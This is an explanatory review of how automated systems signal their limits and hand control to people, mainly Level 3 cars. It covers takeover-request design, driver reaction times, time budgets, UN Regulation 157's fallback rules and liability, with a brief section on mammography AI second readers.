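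Improving the machine may not solve the problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI in Norway, including the version used in MASAI. The older version gave the top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings. Under MASAI's rules, the mammograms of the other 55% or so would have had one reader instead of two, though some of those cancers may not have been visible at screening.

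A second opinion can catch confident errors if it comes from a person or machine that makes different mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI missed 8 of 95 cancers, and at least one human first reader missed 15. Seven of the 8 cancers the AI missed appeared as a mass, compared with 7 of the 15 that people missed. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the AI and the radiologists had somewhat different weaknesses.

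The person giving the second opinion must also recognise when the machine is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past mammograms from 50,000 British women to test replacing one of the two readers with AI. The radiologists who settled disagreements corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but also overruled it for some women who were later diagnosed with cancer.

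Another safeguard is to send a random sample of confident cases to a person. If a machine makes 10,000 decisions with 99% confidence and a person checks 100 of them, the person should find about one error. Finding five would suggest that the machine is overconfident. These checks would miss most errors, but they can reveal that the threshold for asking a person needs to change. They work best when the person can quickly establish the right answer, which is often impossible in cancer screening. MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had not found.

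## How should a machine signal its limits and ask a person to take over?

A car that estimates it will soon be unable to cope has to tell the driver. It can sound an alarm when it reaches a limit, or it can show continuously how well it is coping. With an alarm, the driver can ignore the road until it sounds, but then has only a few seconds to look up and understand the situation. A continuous display lets the driver prepare, but only if the driver keeps glancing at it, which takes away some of the freedom that makes Level 3 driving attractive.

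Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew up design rules from 120 articles and revised them with practitioners. For simple, predictable situations they recommend displays that pop up under set conditions, and for complex, uncertain ones, displays that are always present. A motorway journey includes both kinds of situation, since a map shows where the motorway ends but nobody can predict exactly when fog will become too thick for the cameras.

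### Displays of uncertainty

An uncertainty display shows the driver how likely the car is to need help. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers an uncertain face when the car was in an unclear situation. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol, and they trusted the car more. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a row of seven bars. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer but took over faster. They trusted the car less, which the researchers considered a better match to what it could do.

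In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested a display on 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway through patches of fog while the driver searched for shapes on a tablet. For some drivers, the instrument panel showed a picture of a heart that beat faster as the fog thickened, from 50 to 140 beats a minute. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. After about 20 minutes, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

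| | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Shortest time left before a collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

The difference in reaction time may be due to chance, but the drivers with the heartbeat kept further from a collision and swerved less. In the thick fog before the takeover request, they had shifted about 22 percentage points of their looking time from the tablet to the road. The other drivers did not change where they looked, although they could see the fog through the windscreen. The drivers with the heartbeat also trusted the car less as visibility fell, while the other drivers' trust did not vary with the fog.

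The display also had drawbacks. Drivers spent 12% of their time looking at it in the period before the request, completed fewer searches even in clear air and reported more effort. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would make this effort for long in a car that hardly ever fails.

A larger experiment gave drivers something more entertaining to look at. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, had 215 people watch short documentaries during a drive of about 14 minutes. The videos played on a head-up display, which places an image in the driver's view of the road. For one group, bars beside the video grew and turned from green to red as the car became less certain. For another, the words "check environment" replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while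 the sound continued. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the video.

| Group | Time looking at the video display | Part of that time when uncertainty was not high |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not draw people's eyes to the road. Drivers who saw only the bars spent slightly more time watching the video, which may be due to chance, but they were also visibly late to look at a hazard near the end. Interrupting the video did make drivers look up more. They did so even while the video was playing, so the effect did not come only from removing the picture. These drivers rated the system just as usable as the other groups did. The study measured where people looked but not how well they took over.

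Kunze's display may have worked better than the bars because its red flash drew attention to each increase in uncertainty. Drivers may also treat a display as a substitute for watching the road. Helldin's drivers looked away for longer when they had a display, and Gerber and colleagues found that the group with only the bars concentrated most on the video when uncertainty was high.

An early alert is a compromise between a continuous display and a single alarm. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) showed 60 people online simulations of a takeover request, with and without an earlier alert that the car was uncertain. With the alert, people better understood the reason for the request and rated themselves as better prepared, but switching from another task became only modestly easier. These results are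 mostly opinions, and the participants were not in a car.

### Failures that the car does not detect

Alarms and uncertainty displays work only if the car detects its own difficulty. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied silent failures, in which the car misses a hazard and never asks the driver to take over. Their 48 drivers used a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road. Some saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the car had detected, some saw a green line showing its planned path, some saw both, and some saw neither. If the car missed a pedestrian, the box was absent or the line ran straight through the person.

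The boxes improved situation awareness the most, and that awareness seemed to explain how the displays improved takeovers. The planned path increased trust the most, but more trust may not help when the car is about to hit someone. Each driver also experienced six failures in one session, which gave them a good reason to look for missing boxes. Drivers can notice a missing box only if they can see the pedestrian, so this kind of display suits a Level 2 driver much better than a Level 3 driver who is reading email.

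### Sound, light, vibration and speech

A takeover request has to reach a driver who may be looking at a phone, listening to music or both. A light works only if it is in view. A sound can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, as long as the driver can hear it. A driver can feel the seat vibrate without looking or listening, but vibration carries little information. Speech can explain the problem but takes time.

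Designers therefore combine signals. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises a 2015 experiment in which Politis and colleagues tested every combination of sound, light and vibration. Drivers returned to manual control faster when urgent requests used more than one sense, and they took over less well when the signal was only a light.

*Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Cui, 2025) compared four combinations of visual, spoken and vibration requests with 30 people who were watching a television series on a phone. The visual request was a red message on the instrument panel, which grew larger if the driver had not reacted after two seconds. The spoken request was "Please take over the vehicle immediately", and the vibration came from a massage cushion. Each request came seven seconds before the car would have hit an obstacle, such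 as a pedestrian or a crashed car.

| Signals | Average reaction time | Time to grasp the wheel and brake | Failed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, speech and vibration | 0.99 s | 2.07 s | 1 of 29 |
| Visual and speech | 1.43 s | 2.12 s | 2 of 28 |
| Speech and vibration | 1.54 s | 2.01 s | 2 of 29 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.82 s | 3.51 s | 8 of 28 |

The combination without speech was clearly the worst. Drivers who received it also came within a second of a collision more often (36%, compared with 18% across all four combinations). Adding a third signal to a pair that already included speech made little difference beyond slightly faster reactions.

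Wang, Wang and Cui also suggest that vibration makes drivers brake harder, but this needs better evidence. Drivers braked harder after speech with vibration than after speech with a visual message, but they braked most gently after speech, vibration and a visual message together. The paper also reports the braking result as significant, although the test statistic it gives is far too small.

*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested silent takeover requests on forty people, half of them wearing earplugs and headphones that played white noise. Participants reacted faster to a visual signal with vibration (1.38 seconds on average) than to the visual signal alone (1.61 seconds) or vibration alone (1.65 seconds). Blocking their hearing made no significant difference.

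The two results are compatible because the conditions were very different. Chu's participants had purpose-built vibration motors in the seat and responded to 18 requests each, so they had plenty of practice. Wang's participants felt a massage cushion while absorbed in a television programme, and experienced each combination once. Sound is probably the safest choice for most drivers, but a well-designed silent request can work for people who cannot hear an alert.

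Urgency depends on more than the number of signals. Studies reviewed by Wang, Wang and Cui found that faster speech and certain phrases made a request seem more urgent. A steady vibration also led to quicker takeovers than a moving pattern. But if every message in the car is loud and fast, drivers cannot tell which one requires them to take over. *Buzz Buzz* used a single type of signal to keep drivers informed about the road. Takeover requests usually combine several types, so drivers would be less likely to confuse these updates with a request.

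### One stage or several

When a handover is predictable well in advance, the car can issue the request in stages. Researchers have recommended up to 60 seconds' notice for planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway. But according to *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers*, that much time can make it hard for drivers to judge how urgent the situation is, and they may take risks as a result. The stages are meant to show them how the urgency is growing.

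*When there is no rush to take over* (2026), a Penn State study of 32 drivers in a simulator, compared a single takeover request at motorway exits with a sequence of three stages: information, a warning and a command. The messages used speech, moving images or both. With three stages, drivers looked at the road and took over more quickly, needed less time to prepare, trusted the car more and reported a lower workload. Performance improved most among women and among drivers who waited for the command before starting to take over. This suggests that the early stages can help even people who do not act on them.

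Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Take over Gradually in Conditional Automated Driving*, likewise found that two-stage warnings led to better situation awareness, less stress and better takeovers than a single warning. However, Wang, Wang and Cui cite a study in which staged warnings improved people's experience of the system but had no significant effect on how well they took over.

### What the message should contain

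A useful takeover request covers what has gone wrong, what the car is still doing, what the driver must do and by when. "Please take over the vehicle immediately" gives an order but no reason. The driver does not know whether to look for a pedestrian or a broken sensor, whether the car is still steering, or whether "immediately" means one second or ten.

Suppose the lane markings will end at roadworks in 30 seconds. The car could announce: "Lane markings end at the roadworks ahead. The car is still steering and braking. Take the wheel within 20 seconds."

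The opening sentence shows the driver where to look. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) describes a similar system by Shull and colleagues, which alerts drivers when the car can no longer detect the lane lines, before it drifts out of its lane. The next sentence makes the driver less likely to grab the wheel in a panic. The last gives a clear action and a deadline, which a countdown on the display can update.

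This message takes about eight seconds to say at a normal speaking rate. That is acceptable with 30 seconds to go, but if the car detects the problem only seven seconds ahead, time will run out before the message ends. With so little time, the car should instead sound a tone, vibrate the seat and say "Steer now", and show the explanation as a symbol on the windscreen.

The car should also confirm the handover, for example by displaying "You are steering. Automatic braking is on." Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a machine always show its current mode and what would change it. The Nagoya pilot, who was fighting an autopilot set to climb, needed this information.

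### Why a faster reaction can be worse

Chu and colleagues also varied the information in the request. In their simulator, roadworks blocked the middle lane and the driver had to brake and steer into a lane beside it. One version was a plain alarm, given as either a red circle or a simple vibration. Another indicated which way to steer, and a third showed where another car was approaching from behind.

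Drivers reacted fastest to the plain alarm, in 1.45 seconds on average, compared with about 1.6 seconds for the other versions, but this advantage was no longer significant overall by the time they started to steer. They drove more abruptly after a plain alarm that combined the visual signal with vibration. Their peak acceleration averaged 9.1 m/s², close to the limit of a car's grip on a dry road, compared with 7.6 m/s² when the combined signal showed the approaching car.

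Reaction time in this study ended when the driver first pressed the brake or moved the wheel. A driver who brakes hard without checking the mirror therefore scores better than one who takes an extra fifth of a second to check it and sees a lorry close behind. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites Gold and colleagues, who similarly found that some interfaces produced faster reactions but poorer driving. Reaction time can also fail to show an improvement, as in Kunze's experiment, where the heartbeat made the takeover safer but not significantly faster.

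A slow reaction is no better if the driver failed to notice the request. When the signal combined a visual cue with vibration, Wang's participants reacted slowest and came closest to crashing. Extra time helps only if the driver can spare it and uses it to look around. Chu and colleagues therefore suggest a simple alarm when the driver has only seconds to respond, and more information when there is longer to prepare.

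Extra information can also be hard to understand. When vibration alone indicated which way to steer, drivers took 2.94 seconds to start steering, longer than with any other request in the study. A vibration that moves across the seat may be a poor way to instruct someone who has only just learned what it means.

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Your Interface, Your Control* that the request should also adapt to the road. After two user studies, they suggest giving drivers more time to take over and using a head-up display for harmless events in complex surroundings, and giving them less time and using a display lower down for hazards in simple surroundings. A car can give drivers more time only if it detects the event early enough.

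### False and needless requests

People learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may also switch it off if they can. A driver who has taken over ten times for no apparent reason may finish writing a message before responding to the eleventh request.

It matters whether the request seems needless to the driver, because once the driver has taken the wheel, nobody finds out what the car would have done. A request at roadworks with clear markings looks like a false alarm, even if a dirty camera kept the car from detecting them. Stating the reason may therefore preserve some trust. In the study by Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, people who received the early alert also found the timing of the request more appropriate.

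Designers can reduce false requests by making the car wait for a more reliable forecast, but this leaves the driver less time to take over. Suppose that in a year a car meets 200 doubtful stretches of road and cannot handle 10 of them. Its forecast 15 seconds ahead is so rough that it has to flag 100 stretches to be sure of including those 10. With a forecast 5 seconds ahead, it has to flag only 12.

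| Policy | Requests to take over | Needless requests | Warning before a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request early | 100 | 90 | 15 s |
| Request late | 12 | 2 | 5 s |
| Quiet notice early, request late | 12, after 100 notices | 2 | 15 s if the driver heeds the notice, otherwise 5 s |

Graded warnings give the driver the long warning with few needless requests, and they fit the advice of Jalaeian and colleagues that a machine should interrupt no more forcefully than necessary. But 88 of the 100 notices in this example lead to nothing. If drivers learn to ignore the notices, they will in effect have only five seconds of warning again.

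The experiments on staged requests do not show whether this would happen. At the Penn State motorway exits, the takeover was certain in advance, so the early information was never a false alarm. All of Chu's requests were genuine too, and Kunze's car failed only once.

Gerber's experiment comes closer to a test. The bars were a quiet notice and did not make drivers look up more. The interruptions to the video were harder to ignore, and they ended whenever the car's uncertainty fell. Drivers kept checking the road between interruptions for the rest of the drive. An early notice may therefore have to interrupt people briefly to be useful, but a 14-minute drive cannot show whether they would still look up after months of interruptions that usually led to nothing.

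## How long does a driver need to take over, and what happens if nobody does?

In most experiments, drivers make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake about two to four seconds after a takeover request. Some take more than 20 seconds when they have no reason to hurry, and even those who respond quickly may steer unsteadily for half a minute afterwards. Cars therefore need to be designed to handle a driver who responds late or not at all.

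### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a driver is reading a message on their phone when the car asks them to take over because the lane markings end at roadworks. The driver has to notice the request, look up, and get their hands back on the wheel and a foot near the pedals. They then have to understand the situation (the lane is closing and a lorry is alongside), decide what to do (slow down and merge behind the lorry) and do it. Finally, their steering and speed have to settle. These steps overlap, because a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

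Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found that researchers measure takeover time to different endpoints. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. The review uses the first deliberate input. Two studies it cites found that drivers get ready to move the controls in about the same time in different situations, probably because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. Differences in takeover time between situations therefore seem to come mostly from how long drivers take to understand what is happening and decide what to do.

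Neither measure includes the time a driver needs to settle back into driving. A driver who has turned the wheel by 3 degrees counts as having taken over, even if they have not yet checked the mirror.

### How much takeover times vary

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 520 cases from earlier research and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Liang and colleagues compare this with an average of 1.14 seconds, which they calculate from 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues collected from four manufacturers' road tests. Car owners may not be this fast, because people who test prototypes expect problems and should be watching the road, while a Level 3 driver may be watching a film.

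Most of these studies put drivers under time pressure, but Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton at the University of Southampton studied routine handovers. According to Claims Journal, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) in normal motorway conditions, and the car issued takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and they took longer if they had been doing another task.

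Some of the slowest drivers could probably have taken over faster in an emergency. But Eriksson and Stanton warn against using emergency studies to design routine handovers. A driver with too little time may swerve or brake harshly, which makes sense when avoiding a crash but endangers other people when there is nothing to avoid. Eriksson and Stanton also want designers to allow for the full range of drivers instead of the average driver.

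The average takeover time is a poor guide to how long drivers need, because most respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer. If nine drivers take 2 seconds each and a tenth driver takes 12, the average is 3 seconds. A time budget of twice that would still leave the tenth driver 6 seconds short.

*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) reports that many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and that Mercedes gave them 10 seconds on the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 214 metres in 7 seconds and 306 metres in 10.

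| | Time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average in manufacturers' road tests | 1.14 s | 35 m |
| Average in the 2019 meta-analysis | 2.72 s | 83 m |
| Common time budget in experiments | 7 s | 214 m |
| Mercedes's time budget | 10 s | 306 m |
| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 25.7 s | 785 m |

At about 110 km/h, a car travels 306 metres in 10 seconds. To give the driver 10 seconds' warning without slowing down, it must detect a problem at least that far ahead, which may be impossible if a load has fallen just beyond a bend.

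### Driving after the takeover

Drivers control the car less well for some time after they take the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 110 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers steered more stably when the handover came at a predictable time.

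If a car treats the handover as complete and stops helping as soon as the driver turns the wheel, the driver has no support when their driving is worst. One remedy is to withdraw steering help gradually.

How well someone drives after taking over is also harder to score than how quickly they take over. A long minimum time to collision looks good because the car stayed far from the obstacle, but a driver can achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. Liang and colleagues found no agreed measure of a good takeover and think this can lead studies to opposite conclusions. They recommend combining measurements of the car's movement and the driver's behaviour with the driver's own ratings.

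### Phones, traffic, experience and fatigue

A phone conversation can affect a driver's takeover less than the surrounding traffic does. Körber and colleagues tested this in 2016 with younger and older drivers who had 7 seconds to respond, and Liang and colleagues report the average takeover times.

| Traffic, in vehicles per km of lane | Younger, no task | Younger, on the phone | Older, no task | Older, on the phone |
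|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 2.58 s | 2.76 s | 2.41 s | 2.62 s |
| 10 to 20 | 3.32 s | 3.70 s | 3.41 s | 3.25 s |
| 20 or more | 3.52 s | 3.66 s | 3.41 s | 3.56 s |

Going from light to heavy traffic added about a second in every column. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds, and older drivers in medium traffic were slightly faster with the call than without it. But a conversation leaves the eyes free, so this result may not apply to reading or typing on a phone.

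Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, tested more absorbing tasks. Eighteen people in a simulator listened to music, watched entertainment videos, or read news and summarised it aloud, on a motorway and on city streets. They took longer to respond in the city. Reading news or watching videos generally slowed them more than listening to music, and people summarising news rated their workload highest.

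The data do not clearly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the news task caused the longest delays. Reaction times on the motorway were shortest after music and longest after news, with video in between, but in the city they were longest after video. Only 12 or 13 people had usable data for the main comparisons, and the difference between news and video was tiny. Some of the evidence that drivers reading the news were slower to look back at the road comes from the eye movements of three people. The study gives fair support to the idea that a demanding task on a complicated street is a bad combination, but a carmaker could not use it to decide how much time drivers need to take over.

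Dai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, tested 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers in a moving simulator with either 10 or 30 vehicles per kilometre. Drivers took over significantly faster in the denser traffic, the reverse of Körber's result. Dai and colleagues suggest that differences between driving cultures may be part of the reason. A faster response is not necessarily safer, as the experiments on takeover requests showed.

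Experience had a more consistent effect. Dai's experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and swerved less sharply than the novices. In Liu's study, people with more experience were faster in five of the six conditions. Dai and colleagues also noticed a risk that reaction times do not capture. Some drivers took the wheel with one hand or twisted sharply as they steered, which could put them in the wrong position for the airbag in a crash.

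Spare mental capacity may also help explain why some takeovers go better than others. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) defined it as what the driver is capable of minus what the task demands. In their simulator, 57 people did memory tasks while the car drove, then had 7 seconds to avoid a crash site ahead, and the data covered 466 takeovers. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflexive movements. Those with more spare capacity took over better, judged by both their own ratings and the car's recorded path.

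Participants filled in the questionnaires after each takeover, so some may have rated their ability highly because they had just done well. The study partly guarded against this by also using eye movements. If the result holds, an alert that makes a driver look up quickly is not enough, because the driver may still be unable to manage what they see.

Fatigue is harder to judge from these experiments. Liang and colleagues' review distinguishes it from drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep. A driver can be fatigued without being sleepy, and fatigue can come from long, monotonous monitoring as well as from hard work, so automation can cause it. Both conditions leave fewer mental resources for understanding the road again. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request at least every 45 seconds, and the 57 drivers received theirs within a minute of setting off. Neither group had time to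 become bored, so their results may overstate how well someone two hours into a motorway journey would take over.

### Why too much time can also hurt

A time budget shorter than the takeover time is dangerous. A budget only slightly longer may also be too short, because the driver still has to brake or change lanes after the first input. Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given a 7-second budget had poor situation awareness.

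Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between the time budget and how well a takeover goes as an upside-down U. As the budget grows past the time a driver needs to take over, drivers become safer and more comfortable. After a peak, extra seconds add little safety and the overall result slowly gets worse.

One reason for the decline is that the driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Needlessly early handovers also take up time that the driver could have spent on something else, and may make the driver less alert or less willing to use the system. The right amount of warning also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found that 7 seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

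The decline in this curve reflects comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and nobody has yet measured its exact shape. Older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15, so people differ in what they find too long. The review compares many such studies, including experiments by Gold and colleagues, Clark and Feng, Wan and Wu, Shahini and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues.

| Experiment | Time budgets tested | Average takeover time | Recommended budget |
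|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 2013 | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s | at least 7 s |
| Clark and Feng, 2017 | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| Wan and Wu, 2018 | 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 s | about 2 to 3 s | 10 s |
| Shahini and colleagues, 2023 | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s | at least 8 s |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s | 15 s |

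Drivers often take over more slowly when they have more time, as the 2019 meta-analysis also found. A slow takeover may therefore mean that the driver used the time to look around. A driver who has 7 seconds and takes over in 2.9 still has 4.1 seconds left, which is more than the 2.9 seconds left to a driver who has 5 seconds and takes over in 2.1.

Across ten experiments, Liang and colleagues found that the recommended budget exceeded the takeover time by 6 seconds on average. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because in eight of the ten, the recommended budget was the longest or only one tested, so those experiments could not show whether a longer budget would be better or worse. Without Wu's recommendation of 15 seconds, the average margin is 5.3 seconds.

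### Predicting what this driver needs

Since drivers and situations differ so much, the car could adjust the time budget to each handover. Liang and colleagues propose the formula:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and the manoeuvre that follows the driver's first input. Suppose the car predicts that a driver watching the road will need 3 seconds to take over and that one absorbed in a film will need 8. With a 4-second buffer, their budgets are 7 and 12 seconds. At 110 km/h, the car should issue the request 214 metres before its limit for the attentive driver and 367 metres before its limit for the driver watching the film.

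The car could base the prediction on the traffic around it, the driver's age and past takeovers, the position of their hands and feet, where they are looking, and perhaps their heart rate. The review rates traffic data, steering sensors and pedal sensors as widely validated, and wearable sensors as emerging. It is inconsistent about cameras that track the driver's attention, calling them ready for use in one place and emerging in another.

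No part of the method has firm support yet. If the car wrongly classifies the film-watcher as attentive, a 7-second budget runs out one second before the driver's first input. The buffer is also hard to choose. In a 2021 experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, 4 seconds was the shortest of four buffers that kept collisions below a chosen rate, but a driver who needs longer to take over probably also needs a larger buffer. Liang and colleagues call for experiments that vary each driver's budget from far too short to far too long.

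Liang also limits the idea to handovers that the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, roadworks on a map or approaching bad weather. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the car cannot choose how much time to give the driver and has to brake or avoid the obstacle by itself.

### When nobody responds

The definition of Level 3 does not specify what the car does if the driver ignores a request to take over, but the rules for approving cars can be stricter. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways without the driver's input. The original regulation took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists.

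The car must check throughout the journey that the driver could respond. It must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

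If the car detects in advance that it will reach the end of its domain, it must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. If an unexpected problem arises, such as missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. Any film or game on the car's screens stops as soon as the request is issued, but one on the driver's phone may keep playing.

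The car keeps driving during a takeover request and must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. The driver can take over by steering, or by using the pedals while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel also works, but only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example looking at the road or the mirrors. This helps prevent a handover to someone who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone.

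If the driver has not taken over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the start of the takeover request. After a severe failure, it may begin immediately. The car switches on its hazard lights and heads for the safest stopping place it can reach, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The driver can still take over before the car stops. Once stopped, the car stays there until someone drives it away, and the automation remains unavailable until the engine is restarted.

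The distances below assume that the car holds its speed for the first 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in the first 10 s | Distance while stopping | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 110 km/h | 306 m | 117 m | 422 m | 18 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

A driver who suddenly falls asleep could travel much further. If the car last detected signs of availability just before the driver fell asleep and used the longest permitted intervals, it would allow 30 seconds for new signs, 15 seconds for the warning and 10 seconds for the request. At 110 km/h, it would stop after about 63 seconds and 1.8 kilometres.

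These rules mostly prevent adaptive time budgets from shortening the warning. A car may issue a request earlier if it predicts that the driver will be slow to respond, but it may not delay a request about missing lane markings just because the driver looks alert.

Some simulator experiments also seem harsher than real Level 3 driving should be under the rules. In a typical experiment, the car will hit a stationary vehicle in 7 seconds unless the driver acts. The regulation requires a car to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, so a late response in an approved car should end in an unwanted stop more often than in a crash. The experiments are still useful for studying how people respond.

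### Slowing down and stopping in traffic

The car may slow down while it waits for the driver, which gives the driver more time to take over. If it slows steadily from 110 to 56 km/h over the 10 seconds, it covers 231 metres instead of 306. But the cars behind have to slow down too.

Alms and Wagner (2026), in *Investigating Traffic Effects of Control Transitions in Level 3 Conditional Driving*, simulated handovers on a model of a German motorway. Each automated car opened a larger gap to the vehicle ahead before handing over, and its driver then drove a little worse for a while. An isolated handover did little harm. But when 20% or more of the vehicles were automated and all handed over near the same place, the road carried noticeably less traffic. Risky encounters between vehicles were most frequent when about 20–40% were automated. Spreading the takeover requests along the road reduced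 both problems but did not remove them.

Stopping in the lane adds little risk in a traffic jam, because the vehicles behind are crawling, but it is more dangerous on a fast motorway. A driver approaching at 110 km/h who reacts in 2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 139 metres to stop. Hazard lights give enough warning on a straight road in clear weather, but they may not in fog or when a lorry hides the stopped car until the last moment. Fog can also trigger the takeover request.

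This is probably why the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Reaching the hard shoulder takes the car out of the path of traffic, but crossing a lane can also be dangerous, especially if the car is stopping because a sensor has failed. The regulation therefore permits the lane change only if it reduces the overall risk. If the car cannot reach a better place, it stops in its own lane.

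Stopping in the lane is still better than continuing blindly at speed, and a driver who wakes up has a chance to take over as the car slows, but how much better it is remains uncertain. Alms and Wagner deliberately kept unanswered requests rare in their simulation, at under 3% of handovers, and the resulting manoeuvres lasted only 1 to 3 seconds. They note that longer manoeuvres can seriously disrupt traffic, but they did not measure the danger of a car that stays stopped in the lane. The safest approach is to make such stops rare by asking the driver early and checking that the driver is available before a handover is needed.

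### Who is liable during the handover?

According to S&P Global (2026), the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active. A takeover request does not by itself end this period, because the UN regulation requires the system to keep driving until the driver takes over or the car stops. The most natural reading is that the manufacturer stays responsible for the driving during those 10 seconds. However, the regulation sets conditions for approving vehicles and leaves drivers' duties to national law, so a driver who ignored a clear request might share the blame for what followed.

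Liang and colleagues expect disputes about the time budget. If the budget was too short, the manufacturer may have failed to provide a safe way out, though the driver may also have been unprepared. If it was generous and the driver still crashed, the manufacturer could argue that the driver was negligent, while the driver could reply that constant early warnings had encouraged complacency. Both sides would rely on the car's record of when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver responded. The UN regulation requires cars to store such data, but Liang and colleagues want a standard way to interpret it.

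The hardest case is a crash just after the takeover. Suppose the driver turns the wheel after 3 seconds, the automation switches off, and the car hits a lorry 2 seconds later. The driver was formally in control, but Merat's results suggest that they had not yet regained steady steering. Inagaki and Sheridan's argument about operators with too little time also applies. If the car caused the emergency by requesting the takeover too late, the company that set the time budget should bear at least part of the responsibility.

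### Level 3 in late 2026

Liability is one reason carmakers have retreated from Level 3. A company that is responsible for how a car drives has to test its sensors, decisions and backup systems in many rare situations, which raises the company's costs and legal risk, as 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) explains. A Level 2 system can offer many of the same features while the driver stays responsible.

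German regulators approved Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in late 2021, and the company accepted full responsibility for accidents while it was active. The system worked mainly in motorway traffic jams, in daylight and good weather, and only on roads with detailed maps. Mercedes dropped it from the new S-Class in January 2026. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) reports that the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, admitted in November that the system had been of limited practical use. Mercedes now prioritises Level 2 and plans to go straight to Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in production before 2030.

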